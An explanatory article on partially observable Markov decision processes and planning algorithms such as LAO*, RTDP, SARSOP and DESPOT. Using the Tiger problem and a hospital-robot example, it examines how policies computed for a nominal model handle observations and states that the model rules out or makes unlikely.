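# Policies that specify actions only for the observations their model predicts

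## Policies, observations and the nominal model

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each observation. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle, a game player or a piece of software. For complicated tasks, engineers usually have a program called a planner (or solver) compute the policy rather than writing it by hand. They describe the surroundings and the sensors in a mathematical model, and the planner searches for the policy with the highest average reward in that model. The planner can usually report this average, and some planners also prove that no other policy could do much better.

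Those figures hold only for the model. In use, a sensor may return a reading that has zero or very low probability under the model, or return expected readings more or less often than the model predicts. Nobody has computed the policy's performance under these conditions, and the policy may not specify an action for a reading with zero probability.

The standard framework for planning with imperfect sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Pomdp* (Hahsler and Cassandra, 2025), which describes a software package for such problems, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström. Operations researchers named it in the 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s.

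### The Tiger problem

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a small game with two closed doors that is a common example in this literature. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the left or the right, and 85% of the time the growl comes from the tiger's side. Once a door opens, the game starts over, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

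The tiger's position is the state, which the agent never sees directly. The three choices are the actions, and the two growls are the observations. The history is the full record of actions and observations so far, for example "listened, heard left; listened, heard right". A policy, in its most general form, assigns an action to every history. Its expected value is the total reward averaged over all possible runs of the game, weighted by their probability under the model. Because this game never ends, planners keep the total finite by multiplying each reward by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay.

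If the agent opens a door at the outset, it picks the safe one half the time, so its expected reward is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the agent information.

A POMDP collects the parts of such a problem into one list:

| Part | Meaning | In the Tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | tiger left, tiger right |
| A | the actions | listen, open left, open right |
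| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′ | listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door puts it behind either door with probability 0.5 |
| R(s, a) | reward for action a in state s | −1, +10 or −100 |
| Ω | the list of possible observations | growl left, growl right |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | after listening, 0.85 for the correct side and 0.15 for the wrong one; after opening a door, 0.5 for each |
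| γ | the discount factor | a number below 1 |
| b₀ | the probabilities of the states at the start | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Two of these parts, Ω and O, describe the sensors. Ω is a closed list of observations, and the planner does not plan for any that the designer leaves out.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A history grows with every step, but the agent does not have to store it. It can keep a belief, the probability of each state given the history so far. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no further information about the present state. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

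b′(s′) = [ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) calls the two steps of the update prediction and correction. Prediction is the sum over s, which uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. Correction multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that the state would produce the observation. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the total probability of the observation, makes the new belief add up to 1.

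Listening does not move the tiger, so here the prediction step changes nothing. If the agent starts at 0.5 and hears a growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl from the left gives

(0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 = 0.970.

If the second growl had come from the right, the two products would both have been 0.1275 and the belief would have gone back to 0.5. Contradictory growls cancel exactly, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls heard from the left and the number heard from the right.

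The expected value of opening a door depends on the belief. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected value of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. This is −6.5 points after one growl from the left and +6.7 after two. An agent with one decision left should open the door once b reaches 0.90, where opening and listening both have an expected value of −1. In the endless game, the threshold is harder to derive because it depends on future rounds and on the accuracy of the sensor. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the best policy for that game as listening until the belief crosses such a threshold, and obtains the policy from a standard solver.

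### The policy as a finite-state controller

For the endless game with 85% accuracy, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to keep listening until one side has growled twice more than the other, and then to open the opposite door. An agent can follow this policy without computing any probabilities. It needs only a finite-state controller, which is a set of memory nodes, each with an action, and a rule for moving to another node after each observation. The Tiger controller has five nodes:

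| Node | Action | Next node after a growl from the left | Next node after a growl from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | listen | Left leads by 1 | Right leads by 1 |
| Left leads by 1 | listen | Left leads by 2 | Start |
| Right leads by 1 | listen | Start | Right leads by 2 |
| Left leads by 2 | open the right door | Start | Start |
| Right leads by 2 | open the left door | Start | Start |

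The growl that follows the opening of a door carries no information, so both columns lead back to Start in the last two rows.

In each pair of growls, both are correct with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225. They disagree with the remaining probability, 0.255, and the controller then returns to Start. A round therefore takes 2 ÷ 0.745, or about 2.7, listens on average. It ends at the safe door 97.0% of the time, and the controller's average gain per round, ignoring the discount, is about 4.0 points.

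When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the sensor's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65, the best controller grew much larger, because the agent then had to hear the tiger on one side five more times than on the other before opening a door was worth the risk.

### Where the nominal model gets its numbers

The nominal model is the single model of dynamics and sensors that a designer used to build a policy and compute its performance. In the Tiger problem, it includes the 85% figure and the list of two sounds. Planning theory assumes such a model is correct. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, look for good strategies "given a complete model of the environment", and their 1998 paper assumes a "complete and correct model". The belief depends on this assumption as much as the policy does. If the 85% is wrong, the belief of 0.970 computed from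 it is wrong too, and the agent has no sign of the error.

One source of the model's observation probabilities is calibration. A designer could put the tiger behind a known door, listen 100 times, and count 85 correct growls. The usual 95% interval for the true accuracy would then run from about 0.78 to 0.92. At 0.78 the five-node controller loses about 1.2 points a round instead of gaining 4.0, so 100 trials would not establish that the policy makes a profit. Calibration also goes out of date. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) mentions cameras that drift and temperature sensors that are damaged after a designer has finalized the model.

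Designers can also fit the numbers to data from the task itself. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) sets up a version of the Tiger problem in which an algorithm learns one unknown parameter of the sensor model over repeated games. The designer still supplies the states and the rest of the structure.

In other models, designers set the numbers by judgement. Pineau and Gordon remark in *POMDP Planning for Robust Robot Control* that POMDP models are "often hand-crafted". They planned for Pearl, a robot built to assist elderly people, which had to find a patient and deliver a reminder. Their model gave Pearl a 0.99 chance of detecting a patient within two metres, and they considered the possibility that the true chance was 0.8.

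Pineau and Gordon also treated the robot's own position as certain in this model. They justified this by noting that the planner's map used two-metre steps, while the robot could typically locate itself to within ten centimetres. Perfect sensing is not always a safe assumption, however, and Kraske and colleagues note that policies designed for fully visible states tend to do worse when the agent must act on noisy observations.

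Designers sometimes simplify a model on purpose. Hahsler and Cassandra favour few states and few distinct observations when people have to follow the policy, as with guidelines for doctors. This makes the policy easier to read and the problem easier to solve. But with a smaller Ω, more of what can really happen either falls outside Ω or has to be treated as one of the observations in it.

### Three kinds of off-nominal observation

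An off-nominal observation is one that the nominal model rules out, makes unlikely, or predicts at the wrong frequency.

Suppose the agent listens and hears nothing. The tiger may be asleep, or the microphone cable may have come loose. Silence is not in Ω, so the controller has no column for it. If the designer adds silence to Ω with probability zero in both states, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the new belief is undefined.

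An observation on the list can also be impossible after a particular history. If the designer assumed perfect hearing, a single growl from the left would set the belief to 1, and a growl from the right on the next listen would have probability zero. Silence and this second growl are both ruled-out observations.

A policy may be undefined for an observation that its model rules out, meaning that it specifies no action to take next. Kraske and colleagues define a finite-state controller so that its rule for changing nodes covers only observations with positive probability at the current node. They do this because they assume that a policy's designer "will only specify actions for observations which can be received under the nominal model", and they add that many solvers guarantee near-optimal results only for that model. They do not report a survey of designers, but the assumption fits how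 expected value is calculated. Anything that follows an observation with zero probability has zero weight in the average, so specifying an action there does not change the policy's score under the model.

A long run of contradictory growls is different because it is possible under the nominal model. Suppose the agent listens twenty times and the two growls in each successive pair disagree. The nominal model gives this a probability of 0.255 to the tenth power, or about one in 860,000. The controller has an entry for every step, so it moves back and forth between Start and its neighbours and keeps listening, losing 1 point each time. After the twentieth growl the belief is back at its starting value of 0.5, although a person in the same position would probably suspect by then that the microphone was faulty.

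Here the policy is defined but unverified. The calculated value of 4.0 points includes such runs, but with so little weight that it barely reflects how well the policy handles them. Opening a door at random after the twentieth growl would lower the value by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. If the contradictions come from a fault, they are no longer rare, and the value is no guide to what the policy will earn.

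The worn microphone is harder to notice. Suppose wear has reduced its accuracy from 85% to 75%. The agent still hears ordinary growls from the left or the right, and the controller has an action for each, so only a count over many rounds would reveal the change. After two growls that agree, the agent's belief is still 0.970, but the true probability is 0.90. A round now takes 3.2 listens on average, the agent meets the tiger in one round out of ten, and the average gain of 4.0 points becomes a loss of 4.2. An agent whose model used the correct accuracy would wait until one side led by three or four growls, and would come out slightly ahead. The policy is again defined but unverified, because the nominal calculation did not cover its value at 75%. The method of Kraske and colleagues computes how large a shift of this kind a given policy can tolerate.

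A wrong frequency can do much less damage. Pineau and Gordon planned a policy for a detection probability of 0.99, then simulated it with a sensor that detected the patient only 80% of the time. Average total reward fell from −9.7 to −13.2. A policy planned for the correct figure of 0.80 scored −13.1, so nearly all of the loss came from the poorer sensor rather than the error in the model. They report that a policy often remains usable when the model doesn't match the robot, but warn that a poor model can sometimes be catastrophic.

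## Why solvers plan only for what the model can reach

The Tiger controller has no entry for silence because silence cannot occur in its model. Many planners leave out far more. They start from one known situation, work out what can follow it under the nominal model, and choose actions only for the situations they can reach. If the model is correct, this does not lower the policy's expected value, and for large problems it is often the only way to get a policy.

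### Reachable sets and closed policies

The definitions are simplest when the agent always sees the true state, which makes the problem a Markov decision process (MDP). A common form is the stochastic shortest-path problem, in which actions have costs and the agent must get from a fixed start state to a goal at the lowest expected cost.

A state s′ is a successor of s under action a if T(s, a, s′) > 0. The reachable set of a policy contains the start state and every state that can be reached from it by repeatedly moving to successors under the policy's actions. Schmalz and Trevizan (2026) call this set the policy envelope in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. A partial policy specifies actions for only some states. It is closed if it specifies an action for every state in its reachable set, except possibly goals, where the action is to stop and many authors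 leave it out. Otherwise the policy is open, and the agent can reach a state for which it has no specified action even when the model is right.

Suppose a hospital robot has to get from its dock to a ward. It can take a corridor, where people sometimes block its way, or a ramp, where it may roll down into the basement.

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock (start) | take the corridor | 1 | Corridor |
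| Dock (start) | take the ramp | 3 | Ramp |
| Corridor | drive on | 1 | Ward with probability 0.8, Corridor with 0.2 |
| Ramp | drive on | 1 | Ward with probability 0.5, Basement with 0.5 |
| Basement | climb back | 3 | Ramp |
| Ward (goal) | stop | 0 | Ward |

The corridor takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so that route has an expected cost of 2.25. The ramp route costs 8. The best policy is therefore to take the corridor, drive on, and stop at the ward. Its reachable set is Dock, Corridor and Ward, so it is closed with entries for these three states and needs no action for Ramp or Basement.

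A state belongs to the reachable set if its probability is above zero, however small. If driving along the corridor had one chance in a thousand of ending in the basement, the expected cost would rise only from 2.25 to 2.26. But a closed policy would then need actions for both Basement and Ramp, since the way out of the basement is over the ramp.

The definitions also apply to POMDPs, with beliefs in place of states. A belief's successors are the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives after each observation with positive probability. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) distinguishes the beliefs reachable from the initial belief b₀ under any sequence of actions from those reachable under an optimal policy. In the Tiger problem, an agent that can listen indefinitely can reach infinitely many beliefs, one for each possible value of left growls minus right growls. Under the five-node controller,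 it reaches only five: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. No policy can reach a belief of 0.6.

### Why the restriction loses nothing under the model

An action at an unreachable state has no effect on expected value, just like an action that follows a ruled-out observation, because every run that visits the state has probability zero. Two policies that agree on the reachable states therefore produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so they have the same expected cost. The hospital robot's cost stays at 2.25 whatever action a designer specifies for the basement.

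Bonet and Geffner, in *Faster Heuristic Search Algorithms for Planning with Uncertainty and Full Feedback*, justify planning from a single start by noting that a planner needs correct values only for the relevant states, which they define as those reachable from the start under the optimal policy. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with a linear program, in which a solver maximizes the value of the start state subject to one inequality for each state and action. The solution contains the best policy and the correct value for the start, but it gives a state off the policy's path a value of 3 instead of the correct 4, because nothing in the program forces that value higher.

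The argument assumes that the model is right about where the agent starts and which transitions have probability zero. If the model is wrong about either, the agent may reach a state that the planner left out. Whether a plan should cover such states anyway is disputed.

A planner that ignores the ramp still has to show that the ramp isn't the better route. A lower bound on the route's cost is enough. Taking the ramp costs 3, and at least one more move has to follow, so the route costs at least 4, which is more than 2.25.

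### How fast a complete plan grows

Designers usually describe a state by a list of variables, such as whether each door is open. Mausam points out in *Advanced MDP Algorithms* that n on-off variables give 2ⁿ states. Thirty variables give more than a billion. Value iteration, the traditional method, repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle, so its memory and running time grow with the total number of states.

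Bonet and Hansen's *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* compares planning only for reachable states to solving a Rubik's Cube. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, too many for a program to list, but a search from one scrambled cube can find a shortest solution by examining a small fraction of them.

Partial observability makes planning harder still. On a 10 × 10 grid, a robot's belief already has 100 entries, as Kurniawati and colleagues note. The number of histories also multiplies with each step, so |A| actions and |Ω| observations give (|A| × |Ω|)ᴰ histories of length D. The Tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 6¹⁰ histories of ten steps, or about 60 million. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and leaves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) uses the usual names for these two kinds of growth, the curse of dimensionality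 and the curse of history.

### LAO∗ and labelled RTDP

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) developed LAO∗, a search algorithm for MDPs with a known start state. It needs a heuristic, a quick estimate of the cost from any state to the goal. The heuristic must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true lowest cost. For the hospital robot, a suitable choice is the cost if every move goes as well as possible: 2 at the dock, 1 in the corridor, 1 on the ramp and 0 at the ward.

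The search on this problem goes as follows:

1. The graph in memory contains only Dock, with an estimate of 2.
2. LAO∗ expands Dock, which means adding its actions and their successors. Corridor and Ramp enter the graph with estimates of 1 each. The corridor route now appears to cost 1 + 1 = 2 and the ramp route 3 + 1 = 4, so the current best policy takes the corridor.
3. This policy leads to Corridor, which LAO∗ has not yet expanded. It does so, and Ward enters the graph. Repeated updates raise the estimate for Corridor from 1 to 1.25 and the estimate for Dock to 2.25.
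4. The best policy still takes the corridor, and every state that it can reach is now either expanded or a goal. The estimates have settled, so the search stops.

At the end, Ramp has no chosen action and still has its initial estimate of 1, although its true cost is 5. Basement never entered memory. A larger worked example in Mausam's lecture ends the same way, with one state generated but never expanded and another never generated.

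The commonly used version is improved LAO∗ (iLAO∗). It avoids much repeated computation by expanding all the unexpanded states on the current policy's path together and updating each state on that path once per pass.

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) reaches a similar result by simulation. It runs repeated trials from the start state, each time taking the action that looks best and drawing the next state at random from the model. It updates the estimate of each state it visits and stores only those estimates. For all other states, it uses the heuristic, as Bonet and Hansen describe. Plain RTDP's trials seldom visit improbable states, so the estimates for those states converge slowly.

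Bonet and Geffner's *Labeled RTDP* addresses this with a systematic check. The algorithm labels a state as solved once the estimates have settled at that state and at every state reachable from it under the current best policy. It stops when the start state is solved. The check treats rare states the same as common ones, and the number of trials has a finite limit, which plain RTDP lacks.

Both algorithms follow a scheme that Bonet and Geffner call Find-and-Revise. A state's residual is the difference between its current estimate and the cost of the best action plus the average estimate of the states that follow. The algorithms look for a state that the current policy can reach and whose residual exceeds a small number ε, update its estimate, and repeat until no such state remains. The estimates are then ε-consistent. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that the residual can still be arbitrarily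 large at states the policy can't reach.

The theorem for the scheme assumes that the goal is reachable from every state, that the initial estimates are admissible, and that updates never lower them. Then the number of updates before the search ends is at most the sum over all states of (true cost − initial estimate), divided by ε. As ε goes to zero, the values approach the optimal ones at all relevant states. The result holds with certainty, but only for one start state and the transition probabilities in the model.

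For any fixed ε, a small residual does not guarantee a small loss. Schmalz and Trevizan's bound for value iteration, which makes the residual small at every state, allows an error as large as ε times the expected number of steps to the goal. With ε = 0.0001 and an expected 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.1. They add that for any ε, value iteration stops with a suboptimal policy on some problem, although in practice a value like 0.0001 gives an optimal or near-optimal policy.

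The restriction saves more work on some problems than on others. Bonet and Geffner tested several algorithms on a racetrack game, in which a car on a slippery road sometimes fails to speed up or slow down as intended. On one square track with 383,950 states, fewer than 1,000 (0.25%) were relevant. On a track called large-b, 18.6% were. Bonet and Hansen caution that the relevant set is not always much smaller than the full set of states and that its size can be hard to guess in advance.

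The heuristic matters just as much. When Bonet and Geffner set all initial estimates to zero on the square track, value iteration took 89 seconds, labelled RTDP took 46 and improved LAO∗ took 187. With an informative heuristic, labelled RTDP finished in 0.4 seconds and improved LAO∗ in 0.9. But computing the heuristic took another 73 seconds, much longer than either search.

A program that keeps the model at run time can also compute an action for a state that the search skipped, by looking one step ahead and using the heuristic to estimate the rest. When Bonet and Geffner tested a simulated car using the heuristic alone, its average cost over 100 runs on each of four tracks was 12 to 15% above the optimum. That is a good result without search, but the tests covered only one kind of problem, and the simulation matched the model exactly.

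Bonet and Geffner also tried leaving out states that are reachable but improbable. This variant plans only for the most plausible outcome or outcomes of each action. They warn that the resulting policy is poor in the states it reaches after a surprise, so the variant plans again from the car's current state once enough surprising outcomes have accumulated. On the largest ring track, it evaluated about 24,000 states instead of 153,000, and the average cost rose from 27.8 to 28.5.

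### SARSOP

Kurniawati and colleagues' SARSOP algorithm applies the idea to POMDPs. It represents a policy as a set of α-vectors, each of which is a list of numbers, one per state, with an action attached. The number for a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state, takes that action, and then follows a particular plan. To choose an action, the agent averages the numbers in each α-vector, weighted by its belief about the state, and takes the action attached to the vector with the highest average.

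With one decision left in the Tiger problem, the vectors are (10, −100) for opening the right door, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (−1, −1) for listening, where the first number applies if the tiger is on the left. If the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6, the expected values are −34, −56 and −1, so it listens. This belief can never occur in the game, so a solver has no reason to consider it, but the vectors still give an action. A SARSOP policy therefore also gives actions for beliefs the solver never sampled, but those actions are extrapolations.

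To build the vectors, SARSOP keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value at each belief it samples. It repeats these steps:

1. Starting at b₀, pick the action with the highest upper bound.
2. For each observation that could follow, multiply its probability by the gap between the bounds at the resulting belief. Pick the observation with the largest product.
3. Add the new belief to the tree and continue from there until going deeper would no longer help to narrow the gap at b₀.
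4. Work back towards b₀, adding new α-vectors and tightening the bounds.
5. Delete the beliefs that lie behind actions now known to be inferior, and the vectors that are no longer best near any remaining belief.

The second step directs the search away from improbable observations. An observation with probability 0.001 and a gap of 100 points scores 0.1, while one with probability 0.5 and a gap of 1 point scores 0.5, so the search explores the second one first. An observation with probability zero scores zero whatever its gap.

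SARSOP stops when the gap at b₀ has shrunk to a target ε or when its time runs out. In the first case, the policy is ε-optimal, meaning that its expected value from b₀ under the nominal model is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds with certainty, but it covers only an average at one belief, so the policy could still cause serious harm on rare branches.

Kurniawati and colleagues use three theorems to explain why they aim for the beliefs that an optimal policy reaches. The theorems measure the size of a set of beliefs by the number of small balls needed to cover it:

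- If a modest number of balls covers everything reachable from b₀ under any actions, a planner can find the optimal value at b₀ to within ε in time that grows with the square of that number.
- If only the part reachable under an optimal policy is small, the problem remains NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.
- If someone supplies the planner with a suitable cover of that smaller part, the problem becomes easy again, with a running time that is polynomial in the number of balls.

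The hard part is therefore finding which beliefs an optimal policy reaches. The balls that cover them have to be small. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted error equal to the largest single-step reward, the third theorem requires a radius of about 0.0013. SARSOP looks for such a cover by sampling, but none of the theorems implies that it will find one quickly.

The experiments compared SARSOP with HSVI2, which Kurniawati and colleagues considered the best earlier solver of this type:

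| Task | States | Actions | Observations | SARSOP (seconds) | HSVI2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 6 | 103 | 72 | 720 |
| Grasping a block | 1,253 | 6 | 96 | 8 | 60 |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 8 | 1,015 | 5,400 | not reached in 7,200 |
| Sampling rocks | 12,545 | 13 | 2 | 400 | 250 |
| Chasing a target (Tag) | 870 | 5 | 30 | 6 | not reached in 7,200 |
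| Following a person at home | 5,408 | 9 | 928 | 960 | 2,880 |

The table gives the time taken to reach a good reward level, which Kurniawati and colleagues had estimated in long preliminary runs, not the time taken to close the gap at b₀. It is therefore evidence of good average performance in simulation, but not proof of ε-optimality. HSVI2 did best on the rock task because it has a shortcut that works well when the robot knows its own position exactly.

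Kurniawati and colleagues also noticed that deleting too many vectors is risky. A policy that is only approximately optimal may pick an action that leads slightly outside the region the solver sampled, where its estimates are poor. They therefore delete a vector only if another one is at least as good throughout a small neighbourhood of each sampled belief. This protects against small departures caused by the solver's own approximations, but offers little protection when a faulty sensor moves the belief far from the sampled region.

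### DESPOT

SARSOP computes its whole policy before the agent starts, whereas DESPOT, the method of Ye and colleagues, plans while the agent is acting. At each step, DESPOT searches ahead from the current belief, carries out the best first action, and updates the belief with the observation received.

DESPOT searches using K random scenarios. Each has a starting state, drawn from the current belief, and a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of every chance event in advance. Given a scenario and a sequence of actions, the model therefore produces exactly one sequence of states and observations. The search tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario.

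The underwater navigation task has 6 actions and 103 observations, so there are 618³, or 236 million, possible three-step histories. With 500 scenarios, the DESPOT tree has at most 6³ × 500 = 108,000 nodes at that depth. Ye and colleagues report good results with as few as 500 scenarios on some large problems. They solved problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states and ran the method in real time on an autonomous golf cart among pedestrians.

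The tree has no branch for an observation that none of the scenarios produced. If such an observation occurs, the plan is to follow a default policy from then on, which may be a simple rule or even random actions. The agent normally updates its belief and searches again before it would need this default, but the missing branches still affect which action looks best now.

If a branch has probability p under a given sequence of actions, all K scenarios miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.001 and K = 500, this is about 0.61. Suppose an accident on that branch loses 10,000 points, so that its true contribution to the average is −10. In 61% of searches, the tree omits the accident. In another 30%, exactly one scenario includes it, and it contributes −20, twice what it should. The planner would need about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including the branch at least once. If p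 is zero, no number of scenarios is enough.

DESPOT also drops some branches that it sampled. A plan fitted to 500 scenarios may do well on those and badly on others, so the search subtracts a penalty λ for each node in the plan. A branch that occurs in only one of 500 scenarios has a weight of 1/500, so, ignoring discounting, DESPOT leaves it to the default policy unless a plan for it beats that policy by more than 500λ per node.

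Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true value V of any policy π taken from such a tree. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and Rmax. With probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of the scenarios, every such policy satisfies

V ≥ [(1 − c) ÷ (1 + c)] × V̂ − [Rmax ÷ ((1 + c)(1 − γ))] × [ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(K D |A| |Ω|)] ÷ (cK)

Here V̂ is the policy's average reward in the K scenarios, |π| is the number of nodes in the plan, D is the depth of the tree, and c is any constant between 0 and 1. Both values assume the current belief and the nominal model, and V includes what the default policy earns on the missing branches. A second theorem compares the plan DESPOT selects with any other policy, including the optimal one. It implies that K need only grow roughly in proportion to the size of a good plan, so problems with small good plans need few scenarios.

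The bound can be uninformative for realistic numbers. With a plan of ten nodes, a depth of 20, 500 scenarios, the 6 actions and 103 observations from before, and τ = 0.05, the right-hand side is negative for every choice of c, even if the plan earns the maximum reward in every scenario. Rewards scaled in this way can never total less than zero, so the bound adds no information. The success with 500 scenarios is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain. A rare disaster also weakens the bound, because shifting the rewards so that a large loss becomes zero increases Rmax.

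### Current use

Schmalz and Trevizan still treat improved LAO∗ and labelled RTDP as the state of the art for solving stochastic shortest-path problems optimally. Their algorithm, CG-iLAO∗, extends improved LAO∗ by leaving out actions as well as states. It starts with only the actions that look best and adds another when it might be better according to the current estimates. On many problems it considers about 40% of the actions that improved LAO∗ does, and on some only 1%. On average it was 2.8 times faster than improved LAO∗ and 3.7 times faster than labelled RTDP. The comparison covers only problems where the agent sees the true state, so it doesn't show how SARSOP or DESPOT would rank today.

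For the hospital robot, CG-iLAO∗ would add only the corridor action when it expands the dock. The ramp would look worse than the corridor from the start, so the algorithm would never add the ramp or the basement to the graph.

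## Observations the model rules out

If the hospital robot ends up in a basement that its planner skipped, it can plan a way out because its model describes the basement. Replanning with the same model does not help after an observation to which the model assigns probability zero. In the Tiger problem, silence is such an observation. It leaves a controller without a next node and makes Bayes' rule divide zero by zero. These failures have different causes, and one can occur without the other.

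### The missing entry in a controller

In the controllers that Kraske and colleagues define, the rule for changing nodes is a partial function, which means that it has no value for some pairs of a node n and an observation o. At node n it covers only the observations in the set

O(n) = { o : Σₛ Z(o | a(n), s) > 0 for all h in H(n) }

Z gives the observation probabilities, a(n) is the action at node n, and H(n) is the set of histories that lead to n. The sum is over the states that are possible after history h.

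If "for all" is taken literally, O(n) includes an observation only if it is possible after every history that leads to node n. This can exclude observations that the agent needs. Suppose the agent's hearing is perfect, but a cautious designer makes it listen twice and open the door opposite the second growl. The controller moves to the same second node whichever growl comes first. The second growl always comes from the same side as the first, so neither a left growl nor a right growl is possible after both histories, and O(n) is empty for that node. The controller has no entry for either growl, although the agent is certain to hear one of them.

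If the definition read "for some h" instead, O(n) would contain both growls and the controller would be closed. This is probably the intended meaning, since Kraske and colleagues assume that designers cover the observations possible under their model. In the ordinary Tiger problem, the two readings give the same O(n) because both growls always have positive probability.

Under the "for some" reading, a controller can have an entry for an observation that its own history rules out. Suppose the agent with perfect hearing hears a growl from the left and then one from the right. A belief tracker would stop at the second growl, because it had already assigned probability 1 to the tiger being on the left. The controller has an entry for a second growl that comes from the right and no record of the first growl, so it opens the left door without detecting the contradiction.

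A missing entry can also distort a policy's calculated value. Kraske and colleagues combine the controller and the model into a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a world state and a memory node. The probability of moving from one pair to another includes only observations for which the controller has an entry. Suppose someone used this formula for the five-node Tiger controller in a model where one listen in a hundred is silent. The probabilities of leaving a listening node would add up to 0.99, and the missing 0.01 would contribute nothing to the value. The formula would in effect treat silence as the end of the process, with no further gains or losses. If every step has a negative reward, ending early is better than any real continuation, so a robot that froze in the corridor would get a higher value than one that reached the ward.

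Kraske and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that observations with probability zero keep probability zero when the sensor changes, so their analysis does not cover silence.

### Small probabilities in place of zeros

The denominator in Bayes' rule is zero when no state that has positive probability under the current belief could have produced the observation. Silence makes it zero under any belief, because the observation model gives silence probability zero in both states. With perfect hearing, contradictory growls also make it zero, because the first growl rules out the only state that could produce the second. Widening the belief to include that state fixes the problem for contradictory growls but not for silence.

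An obvious precaution is to avoid zero probabilities in the model. *Beliefs*, a chapter of a 2022 MIT Press textbook on decision making, advises designers to be careful about assigning zero probability to observations, in case their model is wrong. But small probabilities also cause a difficulty.

Suppose the designer gives silence a probability of 99e when the tiger is on the left and e when it is on the right, where e is some tiny number. An agent with a belief of 0.5 listens and hears nothing. Its new belief that the tiger is on the left is

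(99e × 0.5) ÷ (99e × 0.5 + e × 0.5) = 0.99.

The e cancels, so the result is the same whether e is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. At a belief of 0.99, opening the right door has an expected value of 8.9 points under the model, so the agent opens it. If the designer had swapped the two numbers, the agent would have opened the left door. If the numbers had been equal, the belief would have stayed at 0.5 and the agent would have listened again. The agent's behaviour depends on a ratio that the designer may have picked without much thought.

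The planner's score barely reflects this. With e at one in a billion, an agent with a belief of 0.5 expects silence once in 20 million listens, so swapping the two numbers hardly changes the policy's expected value. As e shrinks, the model and the expected value both approach the originals, but the belief after silence stays at 0.99.

The right ratio depends on why the sensor went silent. In *Missingness-MDPs*, Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) study POMDPs in which each feature of the state is either reported correctly or missing. They show that if the chance of a missing reading depends only on values the agent can observe, or on nothing, that chance cancels in Bayes' rule, so the agent can update its belief without knowing it. If a cable is equally likely to come loose wherever the tiger is, the ratio is 1 and silence should not change the agent's belief.

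If the chance that a reading is missing depends on the hidden value, a missing reading is evidence about that value. In one of Wendland and colleagues' examples, a feature is missing half the time when its value is x and 90% of the time when it is y. An agent that considered the two values equally likely should raise its belief in y to 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64, when the reading is missing. They also point out that computing a policy requires these probabilities even when the belief update does not. For example, whether listening is worth a point depends on how often it will fail.

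Data can supply the ratio only for observations that have occurred. Wendland and colleagues estimate probabilities from recorded runs, so an observation that never appears in those runs gets an estimate of zero, which can later cause a division by zero. They prevent this by adding a small number to every count, which affects the estimates less as the data grow.

The influence of the smoothing assumption does not fade for an observation that never occurs. Suppose a designer records 900 listens with the tiger on the left and 100 with it on the right, none of them silent, and adds 0.1 to each count. The estimated probability of silence is 0.1 ÷ 900.3 on the left and 0.1 ÷ 100.3 on the right. The first silence would then raise the belief that the tiger is on the right from 0.5 to 0.90, only because the designer tested that side less. Pooling the counts from both sides, as Wendland and colleagues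 do when they assume that readings go missing completely at random, would make the two probabilities equal. The answer then depends on the assumption rather than the data.

A finite record also cannot prove that a probability is zero. After 100 listens without a silence, the true chance of silence could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wendland and colleagues' guarantee for their learned policies therefore assumes a known lower limit on the smallest nonzero probability. If that limit were 1% and silence were possible, there would be less than a 5% chance of 299 listens without one.

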